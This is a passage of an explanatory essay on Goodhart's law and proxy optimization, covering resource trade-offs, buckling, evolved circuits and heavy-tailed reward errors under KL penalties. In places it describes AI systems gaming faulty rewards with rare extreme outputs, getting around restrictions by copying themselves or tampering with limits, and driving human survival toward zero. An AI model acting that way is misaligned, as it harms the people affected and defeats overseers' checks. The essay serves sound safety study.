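| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 | no finite number |

At first the optimizer uses up slack in the budget and nobody loses anything. More optimization stops helping at about 3.5 bits, and past about 5.6 bits people are worse off than they would have been without the optimizer. These thresholds would be different in any real problem, but the pattern in the fourth column is more general. Each additional unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the one before, and an optimizer that ignores beauty will keep making that trade however much beauty is lost.

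This would be hard to detect from a sample of ordinary states. As happiness rises from 0 to 2, the most beauty that people can achieve drops only from 4.25 to 4. Someone who studied states in that range might conclude, roughly correctly for those states, that the two features are almost unrelated.

### Where the floor lies

The loss in Neth's example stops at 4.25 only because beauty can't fall below zero. The budget only limits how much the proxy can gain. If beauty could fall to −1,000, the optimizer would take it there to raise happiness from about 4.25 to about 4.32, and true utility would end up near −996.

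When the unmentioned feature is human survival, its floor is zero living people, so the harm is bounded only by extinction. Many of the things people need to live also have floors too low to keep them alive. A city's residents, for example, would die of thirst before its water supply fell to zero litres.

In practice, a feature's floor is often the lowest value to which a particular system can push it. A system that controls only the construction budget can remove a network's noise walls, while one that controls the whole city budget could also close the hospital to pay for track. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the lower bounds as fixed, which is reasonable for a single system. But the floors may be lower for a stronger system than for a weaker one, so the maximum harm can rise even if the proxy stays the same.

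### Neth's objections and his replacements

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong account of when proxies do harm. It is too weak in one way, since his example satisfies compactness, yet people who start at $(2, 2)$ end up better off. Theorem 2 shows that optimization would be terrible if the lower bounds were low enough, but they might not be low enough.

In another way it is too strong, because it rules out every utility function that has a lowest value. To see this, replace $x + y$ with

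$$U = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}}.$$

This function always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as $x + y$ does. The optimizer still ends in the same corner, and people who started at $(3, 3)$ are still worse off. But every state has a utility of at least 0, so the set of feasible states with utility of at least 0 is unbounded and therefore not compact. The objection matters a good deal for the largest risks, because if everyone's death is the worst possible outcome, then utility has a lowest value and Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

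Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, a state that maximizes the proxy is then never one of the best states. His example meets this condition because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. The theorem shows only that maximizing the proxy falls short of the best feasible outcome, so the optimizer could still improve on the present.

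Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than today. When it holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The condition holds at $(3, 3)$, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, and it fails at $(2, 2)$. Neth illustrates it with a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers to publish more, but if the papers became as insignificant as possible, no quantity would make up for it.

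Both conditions also assume less about the utility function than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance only that some states are best. So people who doubt that a number can represent the value of a world can still accept either condition.

When the unmentioned feature is human survival, Actual Balance is the claim that every feasible world without people is worse than the present one. Very few people would deny that. Anyone who accepts it but still expects an indifferent optimizer to be safe must reject one of the assumptions behind Theorem 1. This position is defensible because the assumptions are strong. They could fail if the optimizer never gets close to the proxy's maximum, or if it can't affect whether people live. Neth agrees that a lack of control might prevent the harm, but thinks it would be unwise to count on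 the optimizer always lacking that control.

He also concedes that his results concern only the long run. They describe the state that the optimizer approaches, but predicting how fast it gets there would require much more specific assumptions about the route. (The table above has figures for each stage only because the example specifies every state and the route between them.) Neth recalls John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", and replies that it would be foolish to hope to be dead before the proxies fail. Still, people may replace the proxy or stop the optimizer first, and they can't work out how much time they have from a theorem about the limit.

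### Proxies that leave nothing out

Listing every feature isn't a complete solution either. Neth points out that a proxy can include everything people care about and still weigh it wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that rise with every feature but may trade one against another at the wrong rate. Every state on the frontier, where no feature can increase without another decreasing, is the single best state for some such proxy. Optimizing the worst of these proxies therefore leads to the frontier state that people like least.

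One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant with two goals, serving many meals and satisfying customers. Some proxies that rise with both are still highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and customers are not satisfied at all.

Neth's two-feature example illustrates how wrong the weights have to be to cause serious harm. If the proxy is $x + 0.05y$, the optimizer still drives beauty to zero, exactly as if the proxy had left it out. If the proxy is $x + 0.5y$, beauty gets only half the weight it should, but the optimizer stops at about $(3.74, 2.74)$, where true utility is 6.47, less than 3% below the best possible.

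This tolerance for error exists because the frontier is curved. On a straight frontier, a proxy that adds up weighted features would send the optimizer to one end unless the weights matched the slope exactly. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Russell's remark to support the claim that the best solution to any problem tends to lie at an extreme. That claim is too broad, because it holds for straight frontiers but not always for curved ones.

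Cross and colleagues' theorem also concerns only the worst case. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, Cross writes that the results show catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require an assumption about which proxies are likely, and Cross expects that different reasonable-looking assumptions could make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily high or low.

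### What a simple model can represent

The proofs above are short because the models are simple, and Kovarik and colleagues think this may be a serious problem for the whole approach. They explain their method with an example in which Alice is sure her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points at the Moon's current position and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. Bob's argument can't be tested in a model where the Moon stands still, however carefully Alice does the calculations. Similarly, an argument for human extinction can't be tested in a model unless the model can represent each step of the argument.

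Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell didn't design their model for this purpose, and it lacks several of the steps. One missing step is that what people care about is hard to define. In the recommendation example, community well-being is simply one of four numbers, and the designers leave it out of the proxy because the model doesn't allow a complete one. Without that rule, they could easily avoid the harm. In Neth's example, someone who knew the two features but not their relative importance could tell the optimizer to always raise whichever was lower, and it would go straight to the best state.

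Another limitation is that the optimizer can't break the budget. Kovarik and colleagues want a model to contain at least one way for a system to get around the restrictions that people place on it. The system might act through other agents that respond to what it does, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are physical parts of the world, or exploit effects that its designers didn't know about. An optimizer that moves a point around inside a fixed region can do none of this. The model also contains no account of how people die. One of the features could be labeled "human survival", as above, but the model would represent deaths only as a decrease in that number.

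Kovarik and colleagues add that a model can be analysed rigorously only if excellent experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Experts can do this for some variants of poker but not for the real world. Each of the other conditions makes a model more like the real world, and so harder to analyse. They haven't proved that no model can satisfy all the conditions at once, but if none can, any model simple enough to analyse leaves out something that the argument for extinction depends on.

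Proofs that harm stays bounded and proofs of disaster both depend on what their models assume. A proof that harm stays bounded is weak evidence if the model contains no route to disaster. For example, a model that consists only of a chessboard can't show what a powerful system would do if it could affect the room around the board. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that disaster follows partly by assuming that cutting any feature saves resources and that the optimizer can make the cut. If a rigorous proof would be out of reach whether or not the danger is real, the lack of one isn't evidence against the danger, though sceptics sometimes treat it that way.

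Simple models are more reliable for testing whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because a single counterexample, even an artificial one, shows that it doesn't. The argument from indifference is that if a system has no information about people, its harm doesn't grow. In Theorem 1, an optimizer drives a feature to its lowest value without needing any information about that feature. The theorem can't show whether real systems behave like this, or at what level of optimization. Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility of splitting the larger question into parts simple enough to model separately, and competition for resources is probably one of the easier parts to isolate.

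## How strong search leaves familiar conditions

In the resource model, people lose things they care about because the optimizer uses the resources for something else. Side effects can also grow without competition for resources, because a strong search tends to reach conditions that nobody has tested. Engineers may have carefully checked that a proxy tracks what people want, but only in the states they had seen. The proxy's failure outside those states is called extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant relate to the familiar statistical problem of predicting cases outside the sample.

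One example from AI safety writing is a system that learns to treat cancer from records of surgeons cutting out growths. Each operation is scored by how few cancerous cells remained in the patient. Suppose the system can cut out the growth with a scalpel, as the surgeons did, remove it more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. Acid leaves the fewest cancerous cells, so a system that maximizes the score will choose it. The patient's death is a side effect, since the acid would score just as well if the patient survived. The score measured success well in every recorded operation because no surgeon had used acid.

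### Why the highest scores come from untested options

Suppose an engineer draws $k$ options at random and confirms that the proxy works for all of them. An optimizer then examines $N$ more options from the same pool and returns the one with the highest score. Each of the $N + k$ options is equally likely to be the best overall, so the chance that the optimizer's choice scores higher than everything the engineer tested is

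$$\frac{N}{N+k}.$$

With 1,000 tested options, this chance is about 1% if the optimizer examines ten options, 50% if it examines 1,000 and 99.9% if it examines a million. A strong search therefore almost always leaves the tested range of scores, while a weak one usually stays within it. The formula doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

But an option can have an unusual score without being unusual in any single respect. Suppose the score is the sum of several independent features, each following a bell curve. If there are two features, each feature of the best option in a million is about 3.4 standard deviations above average, a value that fewer than one in 3,000 options reach. If there are a hundred, each is only about half a standard deviation above average. An inspector who checked the features one at a time would see nothing odd, although nobody would have tested a design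 with so many favourable features at once. If harm comes from single features at extreme values, the two-feature case is more worrying. If it comes from features interacting, inspecting them separately gives little protection in either case.

### A model that is too simple

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the old relation between proxy and goal can fail. In one, called model insufficiency, the same relation holds everywhere, but people have approximated it with something simpler. In machine learning, for example, people often fit a straight line or a low-degree polynomial to data because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Selection then moves towards the region where those terms are large.

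In an illustration with made-up numbers, an action of size $x$ brings a benefit of $x$ and an unmodelled harm of $0.01x^2$. The designers have tested actions only up to $x = 3$.

| Size of action, x | Benefit | Unmodelled harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | −200 |

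The harm is $x$ percent of the benefit, so in the tested range it is at most 3% and easy to miss. Each additional unit of $x$ adds one unit of benefit and about $0.02x$ of harm, so net value peaks at $x = 50$. If an optimizer's proxy measures only the benefit, its score keeps rising as $x$ increases past that point.

Careful measurement within a narrow range doesn't help much. Suppose the designers measure net value perfectly at many points spread evenly between 0 and 3, and then fit the best straight line through the origin. The line has a slope of 0.9775 and is never wrong by more than 0.023 within that range. At $x = 200$ it predicts a net value of about 195, but the true value is −200. The designers could look for curvature instead, but if each measurement has a random error of 0.1, they would need around 400 measurements to distinguish the curvature from noise with reasonable confidence.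 If they could test up to $x = 30$, where the harm is 9, a handful of measurements would be enough.

The amount of optimization it takes to reach harmful actions depends on how rare large actions are. If an action's size $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, reaching 50 takes about 1,800 bits, and no search by random sampling will get there. But suppose the share of options with a size of at least $x$ is $1/x$. Then one option in fifty has a size of at least 50, where the table shows the best outcome, and reaching that size takes only 5.6 bits. One more bit brings net value down to zero. A second brings it to −200, the worst outcome in the table, after searching four times as many options as it took to reach the best one.

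The example is biased toward a bad outcome because it assumes the missing term is a harm. If the term were a benefit, so that the true value was $x + 0.01x^2$, the designers would find it just as hard to detect, and strong optimization would turn out better than they expected. An insufficient model is a reason to distrust predictions about extreme states, but concluding that those states are bad for people requires a further reason to think the missing terms are mostly harmful.

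### A change of regime

The old relation can also fail because a different relation applies beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of this has a goal $G$ that equals the proxy $M$ plus one quantity below a threshold $a$, and plus another quantity above it:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + c_1 & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + c_2 & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Measurements below $a$ can determine $c_1$ to any precision, but they contain no information about $c_2$. In the quadratic example, by contrast, designers who assumed the right kind of formula could work out what happens at $x = 200$ from enough precise measurements near $x = 3$.

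Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. An instrument may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so the relation between its readings and wind damage changes at those speeds. The relation between height and wind speed also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so someone who had learned it perfectly at low altitude would still predict the wrong wind speed higher up.

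The cancer example is also a change of regime. Fewer cancerous cells meant a healthier patient as long as the surgeon left the rest of the body intact. Another million records of scalpel operations wouldn't show what happens when a treatment destroys the rest of the body, but a little chemistry would. More data and a better formula can fix an insufficient model, while a change of regime requires either tests beyond the boundary or an understanding of why the relation held within it. It is often impossible to tell from inside the tested region which problem lies ahead.

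### Columns and shells on the edge of buckling

Buckling is a change of regime that structural engineers have studied for decades. A thin column or shell under compression shortens very slightly as the load increases, until at some critical load it bends sideways and often collapses. Bushnell (1981), in *Buckling of Shells*, explains that a thin wall is usually several orders of magnitude stiffer against stretching and squeezing than against bending. It can therefore store a lot of energy while hardly changing shape, but it must deform a great deal to absorb the same energy by bending. Bushnell's examples of unexpected failure include a 38-metre steel water tower in Belgium that collapsed in 1972 as workers filled it for the first time.

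Optimization matters here because a light structure can usually fail in more than one way. For example, in a column made of two thin load-bearing plates joined by webs, the plates can wrinkle locally or the whole column can bend. If the column would bend at a much lower load than the one that wrinkles the plates, the designer has wasted material on the plates. The conventional optimum is therefore the design in which both failures occur at the same load.

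In 1962 the engineers Koiter and Skaloud warned that this optimum might be unusually sensitive to small flaws, and van der Neut later confirmed it for the two-plate column. Slight waves in the plates grow under load and reduce their stiffness, towards about 41% of its original value. The column then bends at a load well below the failure load of a perfect column. Bushnell reports that this sensitivity is greatest when the two failure loads are equal. The search for the lightest column therefore leads to the designs for which a theory of perfect columns is least reliable. Experiments on stiffened plastic panels with deliberate imperfections showed the same pattern.

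The optimized column falls further short of its predicted strength than other columns do, but it may still be the best one to build. Bushnell concludes that later calculations tend to support the conventional approach, as long as the designer allows for the extra sensitivity to flaws. For years specialists had called that approach naive and expected that separating the two failure loads would produce lighter structures.

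Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, used a computer search to distribute a limited amount of material among 1,504 possible bars in a column. They modelled the column both as a truss, made of simple rods, and as a frame, whose bars also resist bending. When the search optimized only for stiffness, it bundled long bars near the centre line and left out most of the bracing. This reduced the column's deformation under load by about 80% for the truss and 75% for the frame.

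Ferrari and Sigmund then added buckling requirements and tested each design in simulation with a sideways push one thousandth as strong as the main load. The table compares the results with the starting design.

| Requirement added to stiffness | Predicted buckling load, truss | Predicted buckling load, frame | Actual failure load, truss | Actual failure load, frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% of start | 5% of start | Not below prediction | Not below prediction |
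| Buckling load at least equal to start | 100% of start | 100% of start | 90% of prediction | 99% of prediction |
| Buckling load at least twice the start | 200% of start | 200% of start | 88% of prediction | 98% of prediction |
| Limits on behaviour just after buckling | 370% of start | 390% of start | Not below prediction | Not below prediction |

Without a buckling requirement, the search produced very stiff columns that would buckle under a small fraction of the original load, partly because bracing uses material that could make the column stiffer. When the designers required a minimum buckling load, the search produced trusses that met it exactly, as calculated by the theory of perfect structures. These trusses failed 10–12% below the predicted load when pushed slightly sideways, and the one with the higher requirement failed suddenly at its foot. The starting design had shown no such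 shortfall.

The last row is evidence for the other side. When Ferrari and Sigmund limited how the structure could behave just after it started to buckle, the search spread the material across many more bars and the shortfall disappeared. Compared with columns optimized only for stiffness, the truss column deformed about 20% more under load and the frame column 37% more. Ning and Pellegrino (2013), in *Imperfection-Insensitive Axially Loaded Cylindrical Shells*, likewise included imperfections in their optimization and obtained wavy cylinders that avoid sensitivity to them. A strong search can therefore remove a fragility as effectively as it creates one, if the designers already know about it and include it in the objective. Engineers know about buckling because many structures have buckled, but there may be no such history of failures for an AI system acting in a new domain.

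### Planned and unplanned disturbances

Fragility can also appear when designers plan for accidents, because they plan for particular ones. Carlson and Doyle study this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a simple model of a forest. Trees occupy some squares on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square, and if it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has living trees after the fire.

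If trees are planted at random, yield rises with density up to a critical point and then falls towards zero, because most of the forest becomes one connected mass. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most, given how likely sparks were to land in each place. The resulting forests were dense, with firebreaks between patches of trees, and their yields exceeded 0.9. The patches were small where sparks were common and large where they were rare.

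These optimized forests handle the sparks they were designed for very well, but they are extremely sensitive to anything else. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire spread from one patch to the next. If sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, they often hit the large patches that the search left unprotected, and large fires become more common than small ones. In a random forest, by contrast, small changes in the layout or in where sparks land make no difference to the distribution of fires.

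A smaller example makes the trade easy to calculate. Suppose a forest has two halves with 900 trees each, and the owner can afford ten firebreaks, each of which cuts across one half. Nine sparks in ten land in the northern half. The best plan puts eight firebreaks in the north and two in the south, which gives strips of 100 trees in the north and 300 in the south, and an average loss of

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 300 = 120$$

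trees per spark. Putting five firebreaks in each half gives strips of 150 trees and an average loss of 150, so optimization saves 20%. If the climate changes and nine sparks in ten land in the south, the optimized forest loses 280 trees per spark and the evenly divided one still loses 150.

Carlson and Doyle say their model isn't meant to represent real forests or any other real system, but they think many engineered systems share its main features. A computer network, for example, can cope with losing a router but is very sensitive to software bugs, and small events can set off failures across a power grid that cost billions of dollars. They also mention a standard remedy, which is to accept slightly less than the peak yield to gain more protection against surprises.

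Optimizing a system can accidentally harm the people who depend on it. If an AI system redesigned a region's food supply to cut waste, it would probably remove stocks that are useless in normal years. Consumers would be better off in most years but much worse off in a year unlike those in the data. The extra harm would come from optimizing harder to handle the wrong set of disturbances.

### Circuits that used physics outside the design

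In the examples so far, the search worked with a model that someone had written. Searches that work directly on physical hardware have used effects that no designer had modelled.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure part of a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm repeatedly copied, combined and randomly altered the best candidates so far. The circuit had 100 cells and no clock, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to time. Many people thought the task was impossible. After two or three weeks and about 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, the best circuit performed it perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

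The evolved circuit used its cells as analogue components with continuously varying voltages, whereas a designer treats them as logic gates that output either 0 or 1. Thompson fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Some that mattered had no connected path to the circuit's output. They were apparently affecting their neighbours through some physical interaction that doesn't appear in the circuit diagram.

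Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes a similar experiment with ten transistors, in which the algorithm was supposed to evolve a steady 25 kHz oscillator. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included the known stray electrical effects didn't oscillate.

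Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, because Layzell had found that evolution couldn't get started otherwise. The radio signals were also steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn good scores. The circuits used the printed circuit board's tracks as an aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits had depended on the oscilloscope that measured them and failed when someone unplugged it. One group of oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

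None of these searches contained any information about radios or soldering irons. Each one tried configurations on real hardware and kept those with high scores, so anything in the room that affected the score could become part of the solution. This matters for the argument from indifference because the searches used these objects anyway. The missing information only meant that nobody could have predicted the interaction from the system's description.

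But the circuits harmed nobody, and their strangeness mostly made them useless outside the laboratory. They are good evidence that strong search finds solutions outside the designers' model, but they don't show how often such solutions are dangerous. Bird and Layzell also note that designers can restrict the search to conventional circuits, which are easier to understand but lack the advantages of unconventional ones.

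### When a strong search stays near familiar conditions

A strong search doesn't always lead to extremes. If each further step gains less than the one before, the optimizer may stop at a moderate point, but only if something else counts against going further. For example, replacing a score with its logarithm makes each further gain smaller, but the option with the highest score still has the highest logarithm, so a system choosing among known outcomes will make the same choice.

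Diminishing returns do help when the optimizer pays for each step. Keep the unmodelled harm at $0.01x^2$, and suppose that the score is now

$$10\ln(1+x) - cx,$$

where $c$ is the optimizer's own cost per unit of $x$. The score is highest at $x = 10/c - 1$. If each unit costs 0.5, the optimizer stops at $x = 19$, where the harm is only 3.6. This is a real limit, and searching harder for the best value of $x$ doesn't move it. But a more capable system may also find cheaper ways to act. If the cost falls to 0.05, the optimizer goes on to $x = 199$ and the harm rises to 396. So diminishing returns keep harm down as long as costs stay roughly where they are, and they give much less protection against a system that is good at reducing its costs.

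Harm may also stay low because the system has only a narrow range of options. If the largest action available in the quadratic example is $x = 3$, the harm can never exceed 0.09, however strong the search, and designers can test the whole range in advance. Many useful systems are limited in this way. For example, a program that adjusts the departure times of existing trains by up to five minutes can annoy passengers, but it can't do much other harm.

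It is hard to know that the range really is narrow. Thompson's algorithm could only choose a string of 1,800 bits, and the chip's design guaranteed that no string would damage it. The options included circuits that worked in ways the usual description of the chip doesn't cover, even though the set looked small and safe. But the chip's output was still just a voltage on one pin, so the unexpected behavior could have no wider effect. Limits on what a system can physically affect seem more reliable than limits on the form of its instructions. A string of text, for instance, is narrow in form, but its effects depend on who reads it and what they build.

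### When waste costs the optimizer something

Stronger optimization sometimes reduces side effects because they also hurt the optimizer's objective, as when tired drivers make the trains late. In Carlson and Doyle's forests, burned trees lowered the yield, so when sparks followed the pattern used in the search, the optimized forests had much smaller fires on average than random ones.

This is a good reply to the idea that a powerful system will carelessly break things wherever it goes. Breaking things usually takes energy and material, and an efficient system has better uses for both. For example, a refined machine probably won't leak fuel as a crude one may.

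Whether a stronger optimizer reduces a harm depends on how much of that harm counts in its objective. Suppose a factory has a leak that costs its operator 1 unit a day and the neighbours 100, and fixing it would cost 5 units a day. A system that minimizes the operator's costs will leave the leak alone, and a stronger system will make the same choice more reliably. If it finds a way to fix the leak for less than 1 unit a day, it will do so, and the neighbours will benefit by luck. Efficiency also doesn't remove by-products that are inherent to the process. A furnace that burns its fuel completely produces less soot and carbon monoxide, which are signs of wasted fuel, but it turns that carbon into carbon dioxide instead.

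Scale can also outweigh efficiency. If a better design halves the harm per unit of output but makes the product so cheap that output grows tenfold, total harm is five times as large. A system whose score rises with output has a reason to expand when it becomes more efficient. The reply is therefore strongest for harms that damage the optimizer's own equipment or use up its inputs, in a process whose total size stays fixed, and weakest for by-products the optimizer can release without any loss to itself.

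### From unusual to harmful

A strong search can reach conditions that nobody has tested without hurting anyone. Laser surgery was as absent from the surgeons' records as acid was, yet it would be better for patients than the scalpel. A record-breaking computer chip is very unusual, but its strangeness doesn't affect people's health. A system that avoided everything unfamiliar would avoid acid, but it could never improve much on what people already do.

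Comparing outcomes in more detail can distinguish the laser from the acid. In ordinary operations, patients with good scores probably also survive for years and thank the surgeon, as laser patients would, while acid patients would do neither. But patients who live longer are also more likely to develop dementia, so a system that tried to preserve everything that normally accompanies success would preserve the higher rate of dementia too. Someone has to judge which departures from the usual pattern are bad, because unfamiliarity alone doesn't show that an outcome is bad.

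The argument that unusual states are harmful also needs the premise that people depend on a narrow range of conditions and that the search disturbs some of them. The dependence is easy to support. A change of several degrees in body temperature can kill, as can a few minutes without oxygen, and people also need drinkable water, tolerable air pressure and a climate in which crops grow. If staying alive requires 20 such conditions, and a large physical change has an independent 90% chance of leaving each one within its safe range, then all 20 stay safe only about 12% of the time. If each chance is 99%, all 20 stay safe about 82% of the time. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and the conditions certainly don't vary independently, but the calculation shows why a state that is acceptable in almost every respect can still be deadly.

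This premise also gives a reason, missing from the quadratic example, to expect unmodelled effects to be harmful more often than helpful. Human bodies evolved under present conditions, and people have built their farms and cities around them. A large change made without regard to people is therefore more likely to make things worse than better, just as a random change to a working engine usually makes it run worse. This reason is much weaker for small changes, since a slight change may help about as often as it hurts.

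Whether strong search disturbs familiar conditions depends on what the system does in the world. An optimizer that designs microchips can produce very strange designs without changing the air in the room. One that runs a large share of the world's industry affects temperature, water and land, even if it has no information about why they matter. People can also protect themselves, as they already do with heating in the Arctic and sealed walls on space stations. Such adaptation takes time and resources, so it works better against a change that takes a century than against one that takes a year. A more capable system could probably cause the same change much faster.

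## When hidden errors have extreme values

A proxy can also fail in familiar conditions, because every estimate contains some error. Suppose the transport system ranks networks by a forecast of the travel time each would save. The forecast is too high for some networks and too low for others. The network with the highest forecast is probably a good one, but its forecast is probably too high.

This is regressional Goodhart. Write $V$ for an option's true utility and $X$ for the error in its score, so that the proxy is

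$$U = V + X.$$

A search for high $U$ selects for both high $V$ and high $X$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. How much the error worsens the result depends largely on how common very large errors are.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By symmetry, an option that scores $u$ has an expected true utility of $u/2$. The best of 1,000 options scores about 4.6 and has an expected true utility of 2.3. For the best of a million, those figures are 6.9 and 3.4. Searching directly on true utility would yield 3.2 from 1,000 options and 4.9 from a million. The error therefore removes nearly a third of the gain, but a stronger search still finds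 better options.

High scores split evenly between utility and error because large values become rare so quickly under a bell curve. The likelihood of utility $V$ occurring with error $X$ is proportional to $e^{-(V^2+X^2)/2}$. A score of 10 is therefore about 70 billion times more likely to come from 5 and 5 than from 0 and 10.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can correct for them with Bayes's rule. In this case the correction is to halve every score. The same option still has the highest score, but people now have a realistic estimate of its value.

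### Errors with a heavy tail

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) study what happens when extreme values are less rare. In one of their examples, true utility $V$ and error $X$ each take a value $x$ with likelihood proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$. A total of 100 is then about 60 times more likely to be made up of 100 and 0 than of 50 and 50. A very high score comes almost entirely from true utility or almost entirely from error, and if errors have the heavier tail, it nearly always comes from error.

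In an example with invented numbers, true utility follows the same bell curve as before, and the score is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000. For the other 1 in 1,000, a fault adds an error to the score. The chance that this error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ of at least 1. Faults are equally common among good and bad options.

| Score must exceed | Bits of optimization | Share of qualifying options with a fault | Expected true utility |
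|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 1.7% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 11% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 72% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 99% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 16.6 | almost 100% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 23.3 | almost 100% | 0.02 |

About one option in 3.5 million scores above 5 because its true utility exceeds 5, while about one in 22,000 does so because of a large fault. If the threshold rises to 10, large enough faults become only about four times rarer, at one option in 97,000, but a true utility above 10 becomes rarer than one in $10^{22}$. Nearly every option that passes therefore does so because of a fault. A fault that large puts an option above the threshold almost regardless of its true utility, so these options are about as good as options picked at random.

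Testing would probably miss the problem. A developer who checked 1,000 random options would find one fault on average, and half of all faults are smaller than 1.4.

Thomas and Kwa prove a general version of this result. If error and true utility are independent, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and true utility has a sufficiently thinner tail, then expected true utility returns to its overall average as the threshold rises. Their follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the full proof. Conversely, they prove that if the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does, and true utility has no upper limit, then expected true utility rises without limit.

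The paper acknowledges that its model makes two strong assumptions. The model treats optimization as keeping every option above a threshold, which isn't quite how training works. It also assumes independence, which is doubtful partly because more ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

Developers often limit the damage from a faulty reward by penalizing a model for drifting away from its original behaviour, as OpenAI did in the sentiment experiments. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces output $y$ with probability $Q(y)$ and the trained model produces it with probability $P(y)$, then

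$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

This is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed an output's probability, averaged over the trained model's outputs. It's zero if the two models behave identically.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this KL penalty can fail completely. If rewards are heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some model stays within the limit and has an average reward above the target.

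Such a model gets enormous rewards very rarely. Suppose the original model has a $1/t^3$ chance of producing an output with reward above $t$, and training raises this chance to $10/t$. For $t = 1{,}000$, the trained model produces such an output 1% of the time, which adds about 15 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original model. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it does so only once in 100,000 attempts. The average reward still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the original chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising it to $10/t$ would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large $t$ was, so the method works only for heavy tails.

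When the KL divergence from the original model is close to zero, the average of any light-tailed quantity can hardly change. So if true utility is light-tailed and the reward's error is heavy-tailed, the average reward can rise without bound while true utility barely improves. Likewise, a tight KL limit keeps average damage near its original level if damage is light-tailed under the original model. If damage is heavy-tailed, a model can stay within the limit and still do enormous damage on average, through very rare outputs.

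Kwa and colleagues prove only that such models exist, and training may not find them. When training maximizes reward minus a fixed multiple of the divergence, they think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still increase true utility. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true utility with no upper limit, weakening the divergence penalty raises true utility without limit. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

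Later work has looked for better penalties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs that training has made vastly more common. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio $P/Q$, whereas order-2 Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average ratio. In the example above, the order-2 divergence rises from about 11.5 to 18.4 as $t$ goes from a thousand to a million, so the penalty is larger for the rarer outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed distributions that doesn't include power laws like $1/t^3$.

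*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead estimates the reward's tail separately for each prompt. It favours the highest-scoring answers strongly when the tail is light and more cautiously when it's heavy. Its rewards have a maximum, so a "heavy" tail there means that many answers score close to that maximum.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

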